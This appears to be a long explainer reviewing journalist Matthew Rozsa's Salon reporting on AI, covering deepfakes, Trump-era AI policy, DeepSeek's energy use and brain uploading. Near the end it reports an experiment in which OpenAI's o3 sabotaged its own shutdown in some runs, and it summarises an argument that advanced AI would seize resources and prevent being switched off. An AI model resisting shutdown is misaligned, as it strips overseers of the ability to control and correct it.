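# Matthew Rozsa's reporting on artificial intelligence for Salon

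## Who is Matthew Rozsa, and what did he write about AI?

Matthew Rozsa is a journalist, trained as a historian, who was a staff writer at the online magazine Salon from 2016 through 2025. He first covered politics and later science, especially climate change. Only five of his articles deal with artificial intelligence (AI) or closely related subjects. He wrote about US government policy in early 2019 and about deepfakes in April 2023. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He published two articles on the human brain in December 2024 and one on the energy use of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of ChatGPT, in January 2025.

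DeepSeek and ChatGPT are chatbots, programs that people converse with. Chatbots are now usually built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them answer questions and write. Two other terms come from a wider argument about AI that Salon published during the same years, mostly by other writers. "Existential risk from AI" is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. "AI hype" means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence.

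### Career

Rozsa earned a bachelor's degree in history from Bard College in 2006 and a master's from Rutgers University-Newark in 2012, according to the biography in his Salon author archive, *Matthew Rozsa (page 53)*. His master's thesis was on Grover Cleveland's 1887 State of the Union message, according to his author page at the magazine Reason. He then completed everything but the dissertation for a doctorate in history at Lehigh University, and left after his adviser, John Pettegrew, died.

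Rozsa began publishing in national outlets in 2012. The Metcalf Institute's *Matthew Rozsa* lists freelance work for the Daily Dot, the Good Men Project, MSNBC and Quartz, and a column at Mic. In 2016 he joined Salon, which had been online since November 1995 and was known for political and cultural commentary. Salon reported about 10 million unique visitors a month.

His early work there covered news and politics. An older biography, NationofChange's *Matthew Rozsa*, calls him a "breaking news writer". According to the latest version of his Salon biography, *Matthew Rozsa (page 29)*, he interviewed Jimmy Carter in 2018 and warned repeatedly in 2020 that Donald Trump would refuse to concede the election.

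By the spring of 2021, Rozsa was writing mostly about science. Salon's *Matthew Rozsa (page 78)* lists fifteen articles from about that time, with pictures of Covid vaccines, sea sponges, hadrosaurs, a neutron star and the Amazon rainforest. Only one picture, of Abraham Lincoln and the television host Tucker Carlson, clearly points to politics. *2022 Annual Workshop Fellows* lists him as a fellow of the Metcalf Institute, which trains journalists to cover science and the environment. That year's workshop covered how climate change affects the frequency and severity of floods and how communities adapt, according to the institute's *24th Annual Science Immersion Workshop for Journalists*, so it had little to do with computing. Rozsa wrote about AI as a generalist and relied on the people he interviewed for most of the technical content.

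Rozsa has since left Salon, and the notes under his old articles now describe him as a former staff writer. The magazine closed on 5 November 2026, as Lindsay (2026) reported in *Salon, Pioneering Digital News Website, Shutters After 31 Years*. In its farewell letter, Salon told readers that its publishing model was "no longer sustainable".

There is no known article by Rozsa on AI outside Salon. Reason published his interview with Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, about Covid, autism and climate change. It also ran his essay on Grover Cleveland in January 2025, according to QOSHE's *Matthew Rozsa*, a page on a site that collects columnists' work. He was still at Salon then, so his Salon biography was not quite accurate in describing him as writing "exclusively" for the magazine since 2016, and he could have written about AI for another outlet.

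### The articles on AI

In order of date, the five articles are:

- Early 2019, probably February: "Trump wants artificial intelligence", which appears in Salon's *Topic: Artificial Intelligence (page 8)*. On the Trump administration and AI policy.
- 15 April 2023: *Deepfake videos are so convincing — and so easy to make*. On how people make deepfakes and how to recognise them, partly in the first person, because someone had made one of Rozsa.
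- 16 December 2024: *Death seems “kind of arbitrary”*. On a researcher's case for preserving the brains of dying people in the hope of reviving them later, perhaps on a computer.
- 30 December 2024: *Humans think slower than expected, study finds*. A short report on a study that put the speed of human thought at about 10 bits per second.
- 30 January 2025: *Is DeepSeek really better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini?*. On whether a cheaper chatbot also means less strain on power grids and the climate.

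Only the 2019, 2023 and 2025 articles are about AI in the ordinary sense. The article on brain preservation touches on whether a digital copy of a person would be conscious, and the article on the speed of thought compares brains with computers and Wi-Fi.

The date of the 2019 article is an inference. Salon lists it, without a date, between an item on the companies that won the most patents in 2018 and one on Google's closure of its AI ethics council in April 2019. The article was probably prompted by the executive order that Trump signed on 11 February 2019, which directed the federal government to promote AI. The legal scholar Ryan Calo discussed that order in *President Trump and the Myth of American AI*. The 2019 article's title may also be shorthand, since Salon shortened the headline of the deepfake article to "Deepfakes leading to social problems" in another list, *Topic: Artificial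 Intelligence (page 6)*. The University at Buffalo, where one of the people Rozsa interviewed for the deepfake article works, posted a notice dated the same day, which confirms that article's date.

Rozsa may have written more about AI than this. Salon's lists of AI articles from 2018 to the spring of 2023, including the one under its shorter *Topic: AI* tag, have only the policy and deepfake pieces by him. QOSHE's list runs from 22 November 2024 to the end of January 2025. Neither source would show an article from the eighteen months or so between them, when chatbots became an everyday news subject, or from the rest of 2025. Salon's *Topic: Machine learning* tag has nothing by Rozsa, but that is weak evidence because the deepfake article is missing from it too.

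QOSHE lists 50 of Rozsa's headlines from the ten weeks it covers, 49 of them from Salon. One (2 percent) is about AI, or three (6 percent) if the two brain pieces are included. About fifteen concern climate change and thirteen concern space. The sample is so small that one more or one fewer AI article would change the AI share considerably.

Salon's archive covers a longer period. At fifteen articles a page, the 77 pages before page 78 hold 1,155 articles, all published after the spring of 2021. If two percent of them were about AI, there would be about 23, but only two are known, plus the two about brains. Some of the difference may be articles missing from the lists, and some may be chance, because QOSHE's ten weeks happened to include the week when DeepSeek was widely covered in the news. Two percent is therefore probably a high estimate.

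The same archive suggests that Rozsa published about 25 articles a month, or slightly more than one every working day. Salon's *Matthew Rozsa (page 45)* dates from around December 2022, and the 33 pages between it and page 78 hold nearly 500 articles from about twenty months. The ten weeks covered by QOSHE give a similar rate. A reporter who writes that much, on subjects as varied as bats, asteroids, oil ports and chatbots, has little time to become a specialist in any of them.

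### How an expert-sourced explainer works

The expert-sourced explainer, the form Rozsa used for most of his AI reporting, fits those working conditions. It is a news article that answers a current question mainly by quoting specialists.

His DeepSeek article is the clearest example. It opens with the arrival of the company's new app in January 2025, then raises a question that an ordinary reader might have, which is also the headline. Rozsa put the question to two experts, David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, and Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. He also quoted a marketing executive at the chip company MediaTek, from an Associated Press report, and Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, from a statement. Rozsa's own sentences supply the background and connect the speakers. He gives the verdict through quotations, the last of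 which is from McNamara.

The people in such an article differ in expertise and impartiality. Rolnick works on computing, McNamara works on energy policy, and the MediaTek executive speaks for a company that sells chips for phones, which might run smaller AI models. The article presents their views together and mostly leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each one.

For the deepfake article, Rozsa interviewed the computer scientist Siwei Lyu by email and Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, by direct message. Written answers tend to be fuller and more careful than spoken ones, but they leave less room for follow-up questions. For the brain-preservation article, he approached several scientists and philosophers, who responded to the basic premise of a book they had not been able to read because it had only just come out. Rozsa then took objections to the book's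 author, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a research fellow at Monash University in Melbourne, and printed his replies. That is fairer than leaving the objections unanswered, though critics who have only heard the premise may raise objections that the book already addresses at length.

Rozsa's report on the speed of thought is a different kind of article. He summarised a single study and quoted from the paper, but didn't include an outside specialist's view on whether the result was sound.

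A quotation in an explainer shows only that someone said something and that the reporter thought it worth printing, not that the reporter agrees. In Rozsa's article on brain preservation, Zeleznikow-Johnston said that an uploaded mind would probably be conscious, and he rejected panpsychism, the view that all matter has some element of mind. The philosopher David Skrbina, a panpsychist, argued that a copy of a person would be a second being, not the same one. Rozsa quotes both men at length, but he cannot agree with both and never says whether he agrees with either.

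Rozsa's own views, if they appear at all, are in the sentences he attributes to nobody. In the DeepSeek article, for example, he writes that policymakers and investors should ask which AI programs are truly necessary, and Rolnick makes a similar point a few lines later. Rozsa also sums up the experts' mood as "cautious optimism", which is more optimistic than Rolnick's answer. The first thing he quotes from Rolnick is a warning that almost no information exists on the environmental impact of either chatbot.

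The deepfake article leaves the least doubt about what Rozsa thinks, because he spends several paragraphs describing, in the first person, something that happened to him. Headlines are weaker evidence, because editors often write them. His choice of whom to interview falls in between. A climate reporter who asks a climate policy group about a chatbot shows which side of the subject interests him and makes some answers more likely, but asking the group is not an endorsement of what it says.

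## What did he report about deepfakes and government AI policy?

On 28 February 2023, Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip "Dilbert", posted a deepfake of Matthew Rozsa on Twitter. An anonymous person had altered Rozsa's face and voice so that he seemed to promote the great replacement theory, which in its antisemitic form accuses Jews of plotting to destroy the white race. About six weeks later, Salon published Rozsa's article on how people make such videos. The headline called deepfakes a political threat because they are so convincing and so easy to make.

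Rozsa quotes three people in it. Siwei Lyu is a professor of computer science and engineering at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, had by then spent five years running "Prepare, Don't Panic", an initiative that helps people prepare for deepfakes. Shawn DuBravac founded the Avrio Institute and wrote *Digital Destiny*, a book on how data will change work and daily life.

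The political alarm is mostly Rozsa's own. He writes that everyone will soon be at great risk of having their reputation ruined by a fabricated video, and he calls this "a new political and social crisis". None of the three experts predicts anything like that in the quotations he prints. Gregory thought realistic full-face deepfakes in complex scenes were still too hard to make to appear in, for example, local politics. Lyu's example of serious harm was revenge pornography, in which someone puts a former partner's face onto a performer's body. He said the victims are usually women, so the risk is less even than Rozsa's "everyone" suggests.

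### How people make deepfakes, and why it became easier

As Lyu described the process, someone who wants to fake a celebrity gathers thousands of pictures or clips of them from different angles, in different light and with different expressions. They feed these to a deep neural network, a computer model that learns the features of a face from examples and can then generate new images of it. For a face swap, the model produces the target's face and fits it to the position, angle and lighting of the face in the original video. For lip-syncing, it keeps the target's own face and changes the mouth movements and voice to match new words. The maker may then blend the edges of the altered area into the footage, or correct the lighting and colour.

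Gregory explained that even people who rarely appear on camera are at risk from deepfakes, because the newer tools need far less material than thousands of images, sometimes just a single picture or one short clip of audio. He thought that full-face swaps in real-life scenes remained difficult, but that lip-sync dubbing and "puppetry", in which a person animates a human-looking figure so that it speaks, were among the most accessible methods.

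The video of Rozsa was probably of this simpler kind. It carried the faint watermark of D-ID, a platform that can turn a still photograph into a video of the person talking. Its maker may have needed little more than a photograph of Rozsa and a sample of his voice, and almost any journalist who gives interviews has both online.

Rozsa's own technical statements are less reliable than the quotations. He writes that full face swaps require generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and both improve through the competition. But several popular face-swapping programs used autoencoders instead, which compress one person's face into a short numerical description and rebuild it as somebody else's. The claim about GANs may have come from Gregory, because Rozsa attaches it to a quotation from him.

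Rozsa also describes the image generators Dall-E and Midjourney as less sophisticated than GANs, which was out of date by 2023. Dall-E 2, released in 2022, used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. By 2023, diffusion models had overtaken GANs at producing varied and realistic images. Neither error changes the article's main point, that making a passable fake had become easy, but Lyu's and Gregory's comments are a better guide to the technology than Rozsa's own explanations.

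### How well does the advice on spotting fakes hold up?

DuBravac first advised checking the source, either by tracing a video to its origin or by confirming it with several other sources. He then suggested looking for mouth movements that do not match the words, a head or body that blends badly with the background, and content that makes no sense in context.

Gregory said the signs of an AI-made still image included distorted hands, waxy skin, unrealistic shadows, odd reflections in the eyes and objects that blend into one another. He said AI tools also had trouble putting text into a picture and might get the logo on a police officer's uniform wrong.

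Both men doubted that such clues would be enough. DuBravac said that most people cannot reliably detect a reasonably competent deepfake. Gregory warned that the clues disappear quickly as the systems improve. For instance, he said, people used to think that deepfakes did not blink, "and now they do". Rozsa added that research has found detection notoriously difficult, but he did not name any of that research.

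Gregory's warning has held up better than his list of clues. The leading image generators of 2026 usually draw normal hands and legible words, so a reader who still relies on the 2023 list could take a well-drawn hand as a sign that a picture is real and end up worse off than someone who had never seen the list. DuBravac's advice to check the source is still much more useful because it does not depend on the software's current mistakes. But checking takes more effort, and few people will trace the origin of every clip they scroll past.

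Rozsa's own case is the best evidence in the article on whether people notice clues. The video contained at least two: the fake Rozsa called a Jewish place of worship a "church", and the D-ID watermark was in one corner. Some of his closest friends still thought at first that the video was authentic, and many other people told him they had no idea anyone had altered it. His friends knew his voice, his face and presumably his opinions, which is more than most viewers know about a person in a political video.

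Rozsa knew he had never said those words, so the clues only confirmed this for him. Someone else would have had to notice one wrong word or a faint mark in the corner with no particular reason to look for either.

Still, this is one video, and the reactions come from people who happened to tell him about it. Rozsa reports that more than 50,000 of Adams's followers saw the clip before Twitter removed it, but he does not say how many believed it. Some may have recognised it as a fake and enjoyed it anyway. The case shows that a cheap deepfake can fool people who know its target well, but not how often that happens.

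### Who should deal with deepfakes?

Rozsa writes that the burden falls on journalists because online detection tools are unreliable. Gregory agreed that the media should keep people informed about what the technology can currently do, but he placed the main responsibility on the companies that develop it and the platforms that distribute the results. He said that society cannot just tell people to "stare at the pixels" of everything they see. In his view, the companies and platforms should watermark synthetic content, build systems for detecting it, and record its provenance, meaning where a file came from and how someone changed it. They should also make sure that these traces stay attached as the file spreads.

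The watermark on the video of Rozsa identified the software, but it was so faint that it did little for ordinary viewers, and Twitter took the clip down only after tens of thousands of people had seen it. Rozsa suggests that the maker left clues to avoid breaking the law. A simpler explanation is that D-ID's software added the watermark automatically, in which case it was an early and weak version of what Gregory wanted from the companies. For his proposal to work, platforms would have to read such marks themselves and display a warning that nobody could miss. The proposal would also do nothing about fakes from software that adds no mark.

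DuBravac expected video platforms to eventually make users acknowledge that they had the right to use the footage they were altering. This requirement might deter careless users and make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it would do little to stop an anonymous person who intended to deceive.

Rozsa does not ask what governments should do. None of his experts calls for a new law in the remarks he quotes, which is surprising because the article is about a political threat and Rozsa had covered politics for years.

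### Were deepfakes a political threat?

Rozsa's evidence for the threat is mainly examples. He mentions deepfakes of Donald Trump, Pope Francis and Elon Musk, and treats one of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as perhaps the most ominous. In that video, from March 2022, a fake Zelenskyy told his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Rozsa correctly writes that it "attempted" to dupe Ukrainians. It failed, and the army kept fighting after the real Zelenskyy quickly responded with a video of his own.

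The episode supports Rozsa's claim that people will use deepfakes for political ends, but it also shows that a famous target has defences a private person lacks. A president can reach the whole country within hours, and journalists will immediately check a video of him. Rozsa had to wait for Twitter to act while the clip circulated among people who did not know him.

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, still won easily with write-in votes. Gregory had named fake audio as one of the things that were "increasingly easy to do", but the headline and Rozsa's definition of a deepfake covered only video.

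Neither case shows that a deepfake changed the result of a vote. A researcher would need to know how many people saw or heard the fake, believed it, and then voted differently or stayed home. Rozsa gives no such figures for any election. His article gives good reason to think that cheap fakes can harm individuals, including people who write about politics, but much weaker reason to expect a general political crisis.

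### The 2019 article on Trump and AI

Rozsa wrote the earlier article while he was a political reporter. Salon lists only its title, "Trump wants artificial intelligence", and his name, so its link to the executive order of 11 February 2019 is inferred. It is not known what Rozsa thought of Trump's policy or whom he quoted.

Salon's *Latest*, a list of stories from about 14 February that year, has three articles by Rozsa. They cover the bipartisan defence of Elliott Abrams, Trump's envoy to Venezuela, after an exchange with the congresswoman Ilhan Omar; a court's finding that Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, had lied to investigators; and a House vote to end US involvement in the Saudi war in Yemen. The AI article isn't on the list, but that is only weak evidence against a February date, because the list covers little more than a day and Trump had signed the order three days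 earlier. If Rozsa did write about the order that week, it was one of several White House stories he was covering.

Trump launched the American AI Initiative with the order. Its opening section, in The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), describes the United States as the world leader in AI research and deployment and treats keeping that lead as a matter of economic and national security. The White House summary, in The American Presidency Project's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also emphasizes research and investment.

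The order required federal agencies that conduct or fund research to treat AI as a priority and reflect that in future budget proposals, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, was to oversee the work.

The obvious weakness of Trump's plan was that it contained no details of funding. O'Brien (2019) reported this for the Associated Press in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, and noted that China and other countries had already pledged large investments. A president can tell agencies to favour AI, but Congress controls their budgets. Unless Congress provides more money, an agency that spends more on AI has to spend less on something else.

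No later article by Rozsa on AI law or regulation is known, but the lists of his work are incomplete, so one may exist. He had an occasion to write about the subject on January 23, 2025, when Trump signed an order to revoke earlier policies that it said "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025). Rozsa's next known article on AI, published a week later, was about DeepSeek's energy use.

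Federal policy has since continued in the same direction. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states that enforce them, according to a student newspaper column, *Trump's AI executive order is about 'wokeness,' not national security* (Barry, 2026). John Davisson, litigation director at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that the order identified no legal authority for overriding state laws (EPIC, *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation*, 2025). An order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, that order expressly rules out any reading that would make government approval compulsory.

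## What did he report about chatbots, extinction risk and machine minds?

Rozsa's only known article about a chatbot appeared in Salon on 30 January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for a fraction of what American companies spend. Rozsa asked whether that made the app better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini, and none of the people he quoted clearly said it did.

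### What the experts said about DeepSeek

David Rolnick doubted that DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed massively, though he had almost no data on either. He thought how much people use a chatbot mattered more than which one they pick, and said the environmental gain from choosing one model over another would "pale in comparison" to the effect of deciding whether to use one at all. He also questioned whether most current uses bring any benefit.

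Rahul Sandhil, the MediaTek executive, was more hopeful. DeepSeek published its model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Some routine queries might therefore move from data centres to phones. The full model is far too big for a phone, with 671 billion weights that need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions that can run on a phone or laptop, but they give worse answers, and other companies already offered small models.

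Anthony Cohn pointed out that DeepSeek's models handled only language, and that speech, images and video require much more computing. Rozsa suggested that this could explain DeepSeek's apparently smaller impact. The limit to language is probably not the main reason, because Meta's Llama 3.1 also handled only text and still took about eleven times as much chip time to train.

Julie McNamara wanted regulators to question the forecasts of electricity demand that fossil fuel companies use to justify new gas plants. Her argument depends only on those forecasts being uncertain, and a sudden fall in the cost of training was good evidence that they were. It holds even if DeepSeek is no greener than ChatGPT. But a forecast can also be too low. In January 2025, Meta planned to spend $60 to $65 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, and by October it had raised the figure to at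 least $70 billion.

Rozsa's own wording is closer to McNamara's view than to Sandhil's. He mentions the bright future that AI "will allegedly usher in", and says policymakers should acknowledge that companies could develop AI without a catastrophic carbon footprint. The claim about the carbon footprint goes further than his evidence, because Rolnick had so little data.

Rozsa appears to be wrong when he writes that AI strains power grids so much that "some tech companies like Google and Meta have reopened coal plants". There is no known case of either company doing so. He may have had in mind an October 2024 Washington Post story about Omaha, Nebraska, where the local utility had postponed its plan to stop burning coal at one plant while demand from data centres, including Google's and Meta's, was growing. The plant had never closed, and the utility made the decision. The extra coal is still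 a harm of the data centres, so an accurate sentence would have supported Rozsa's point almost as well.

His statement that US data centres would double or triple their energy use by 2028 is sounder. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had estimated in December 2024 that it would rise from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580.

### Does cheaper training mean less energy?

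Rozsa gives no figures for training, although they were the main reason to think that DeepSeek might be greener. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.78 million GPU-hours to train and Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million, according to an analysis by the French software company Greenly that Tech Brew (2025) reported. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Both numbers match the figures DeepSeek and Meta had published, so Greenly's analysis is not an independent check.

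Most of the gap comes from the design of the models. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word or piece of a word it processes, while the largest Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use and the amount of text. Both models learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text, so Llama should have needed about eleven times as much computing (405 divided by 37), and it did.

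Chip-hours measure time. Total energy use is chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws, plus the electricity for cooling and the rest of the machines. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chips, and DeepSeek used the H800, a version Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. Both can draw up to about 700 watts. If they had run at full power throughout, the chips alone would have used about 2 gigawatt-hours for V3 and 22 for Llama.

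So DeepSeek probably did save a lot of energy on that training run, but its count leaves out the earlier experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1, the model behind most of the excitement. Llama is also not one of the two rivals in Rozsa's headline, and OpenAI and Google have not published comparable figures for their models.

The climate impact also depends on the power supply. China gets more than half of its electricity from coal, so generating a kilowatt-hour there emits roughly 50% more carbon dioxide than in the United States. Neither Rozsa nor anyone he quotes mentions this, which is surprising for a climate reporter writing about a Chinese company.

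### How much energy does an answer take?

A company trains a model once but may answer billions of questions with it. The energy used to answer them is the energy per question multiplied by the number of questions. If a more efficient model cuts the energy per question by 90 percent but people ask ten times as many, the total stays the same. If they ask twenty times as many, it doubles.

Howson (2025) warned in *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache* that this was the likely outcome. He relied on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The paradox doesn't always hold, because total use rises only if demand grows by more than efficiency does. Other experts quoted in Eco-Business' *DeepSeek will not solve AI's climate problem* also doubted that DeepSeek's climate impact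 would be lower than that of Western models.

Companies began to publish energy figures per query a few months after Rozsa's article. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. In August Google published a more detailed measurement, which included cooling and idle machines. Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second, and that this figure had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. The median is a poor guide to total energy use, though, because a small share of very long requests can use most of the energy.

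These numbers support Rolnick's emphasis on use. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, 26 days of those prompts would use as much energy as the chips that trained Llama 3.1 could have used in the whole training run. Training therefore cannot be the most carbon-intensive step for a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, though Tech Brew says it usually is.

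The length of DeepSeek's answers is a further problem. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. *Reasoning Boosts Carbon Emissions* compared 14 open-weight models and found that those that generate more text have a bigger carbon footprint. The day after Rozsa's article, MIT Technology Review reported a small test with 40 prompts, in which a cut-down version of R1 used 87 percent more energy than a Meta model of the same size. The two used similar energy per word, but R1 wrote far more words.

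In December 2025, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, who run a project that rates the energy use of AI models, published a test of a small version of R1. It used about 50 watt-hours to answer 1,000 prompts with reasoning switched off and 7,626 with reasoning on, or about 150 times as much. Switching on reasoning may therefore change a user's energy use far more than moving from ChatGPT to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not published a figure like Google's for its own app, so Rozsa's headline question still has no firm answer.

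### Could a preserved brain live on in a computer?

Two articles about the brain from December 2024 are the closest Rozsa is known to have come to writing about machine minds. The first, in Salon, covers the book *The Future Loves You*, in which Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that a person's memories and personality depend on the connectome, the complete map of the connections between their brain cells. If doctors could preserve those connections when someone dies, people in the future might simulate the brain on a powerful computer or grow a new one from stem cells.

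Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, objected that the connections change constantly, so a map would show them at only one moment. He also doubted that consciousness can exist without a body, because the brain and the rest of the body constantly exchange chemical signals.

Zeleznikow-Johnston replied to the first point with an example from surgery. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18°C, which stops all brain activity for up to an hour, and the patients wake with their long-term memories intact. This is good evidence that memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity. But the surgeons are rewarming the same living brain. Nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain or rebuilt a person from one.

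Rozsa quoted only one neuroscientist who was sceptical, but neuroscientists are more divided than that suggests. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published in 2025, about 70 percent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between cells and the strength of those connections. The respondents' median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information to simulate the person.

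Rozsa also cites a study in *Frontiers in Medical Technology* whose authors thought current methods had a "non-negligible chance" of allowing people to be restored one day. He does not tell readers that Zeleznikow-Johnston was a co-author, or that other co-authors worked for organisations that preserve brains. Readers could easily have taken the study for independent support for Zeleznikow-Johnston's case.

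The philosophers Rozsa interviewed were more concerned with whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Luke Roelofs of New York University separated two meanings of "consciousness". One is the general ability to have experiences, which a preserved brain, a digital copy or an AI system might one day have. The other is a particular person's consciousness, which a copy would need to have for that person to live forever. Hedda Hassel Mørch, of Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences, thought that on most theories consciousness would return if someone revived a preserved brain in nearly the same physical state. Her answer is about the original brain and leaves open what would happen with a simulation.

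Zeleznikow-Johnston's confidence about uploads comes from functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an AI that did the right things could also be conscious. But he was talking about a copy of a brain that everybody agrees was conscious. A chatbot is not a copy of anyone's brain, so his argument gives little reason to think ChatGPT has experiences.

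### How slow is human thought?

Two weeks later, Rozsa reported in Salon on the 10-bits-per-second study, which had appeared in the journal *Neuron*. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. For the study, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected existing results from research papers, popular articles and Guinness World Records, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Rozsa wrote that the researchers "figured out" how fast people solve a Rubik's Cube or play Tetris, which sounds as though they had tested people.

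In one of their examples, the Mongolian memory champion Munkhshur Narmandakh memorised 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes in 2019. Each digit is one bit, and 1,467 bits in 300 seconds is 4.9 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister gave in an article on Portside.

Rozsa compares the result with Wi-Fi, which carries hundreds of millions of bits per second. The Wi-Fi figure counts all the data that passes through, while Zheng and Meister counted only the choices that show up in a person's behaviour. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in the same Portside article that they had left out the unconscious signals needed to stand or walk. With those included, the rate would be much higher.

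His figure for the eye, 100 million bits per second, also differs from Portside's 1.6 billion. Both may be correct, because the larger number is for the light-sensitive cells of one eye and the smaller one is probably for the optic nerve, which carries a compressed version of their signals to the brain.

Rozsa left out what Zheng and Meister said about machines. They argued that a direct link between a brain and a computer would still run at about 10 bits per second, according to *Caltech Scientists Discover the Surprising Speed Limit of Human Thought* (Dajose, 2025). If they are right, people could not keep up with fast computers simply by connecting their brains to them. But processing speed doesn't settle whether a computer could have a mind, since a person thinking at 10 bits per second is conscious and nobody supposes that a Wi-Fi router, which is far faster, is conscious too.

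### Sentience, extinction and hype

Rozsa has no known article on whether an AI could be sentient, or able to feel, but others at Salon wrote about it. *ChatGPT isn't sentient. Could we build a chatbot that is?* (2023) is a Salon interview with Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington. Its byline gives the job title "National Affairs Editor", which Rozsa did not hold.

In Salon's *Humans think — AI, not so much* (2025), Carlyn Zwarenstein argued that human intelligence depends partly on specialised brain cells that AI lacks. Her best example is a single cell in a patient's brain that fired during clips of "The Simpsons" and again just before the patient recalled seeing them. She writes that AI "just doesn't work like that", but the contrast is weaker than she suggests, because in 2021 researchers at OpenAI found an artificial neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man,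 drawings of him and his written name.

No known article by Rozsa is about AI causing human extinction, or about the statement on that risk published by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement described the risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres had made the case the previous summer in Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022). Torres repeated a familiar argument that AI far more capable than any human might pursue a goal its makers had specified badly, and would have reason to seize resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. Torres added that a system able to kill all humans in this way could also destroy the rest of the biosphere, and called for an environmental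 movement against such AI, similar to Extinction Rebellion.

In a later experiment, in 2025, the research group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown anyway. This gives some support to the part of the argument about switching AI off, but it falls far short of showing a threat to all life. The model may simply have learned in training to finish its tasks no matter what.

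Gary N. Smith, an economist, and Jeffrey Lee Funk, a technology consultant, took almost the opposite view of AI. Their headlines in Salon's *Artificial Intelligence* listing include "The ChatGPT grift" and "Chatbots are having a Tulipmania moment". They argued that chatbots predict likely words without understanding them, so businesses could not rely on their answers and investors were buying into a bubble. The claim about understanding is less convincing now, because in July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

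The claim about a bubble is harder to judge. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion by the end of 2025, so customers clearly found the product worth paying for, but the company was still spending more than it earned. Rozsa noted in the DeepSeek article that OpenAI had yet to make a profit, but he didn't say whether this meant investors had overpaid.
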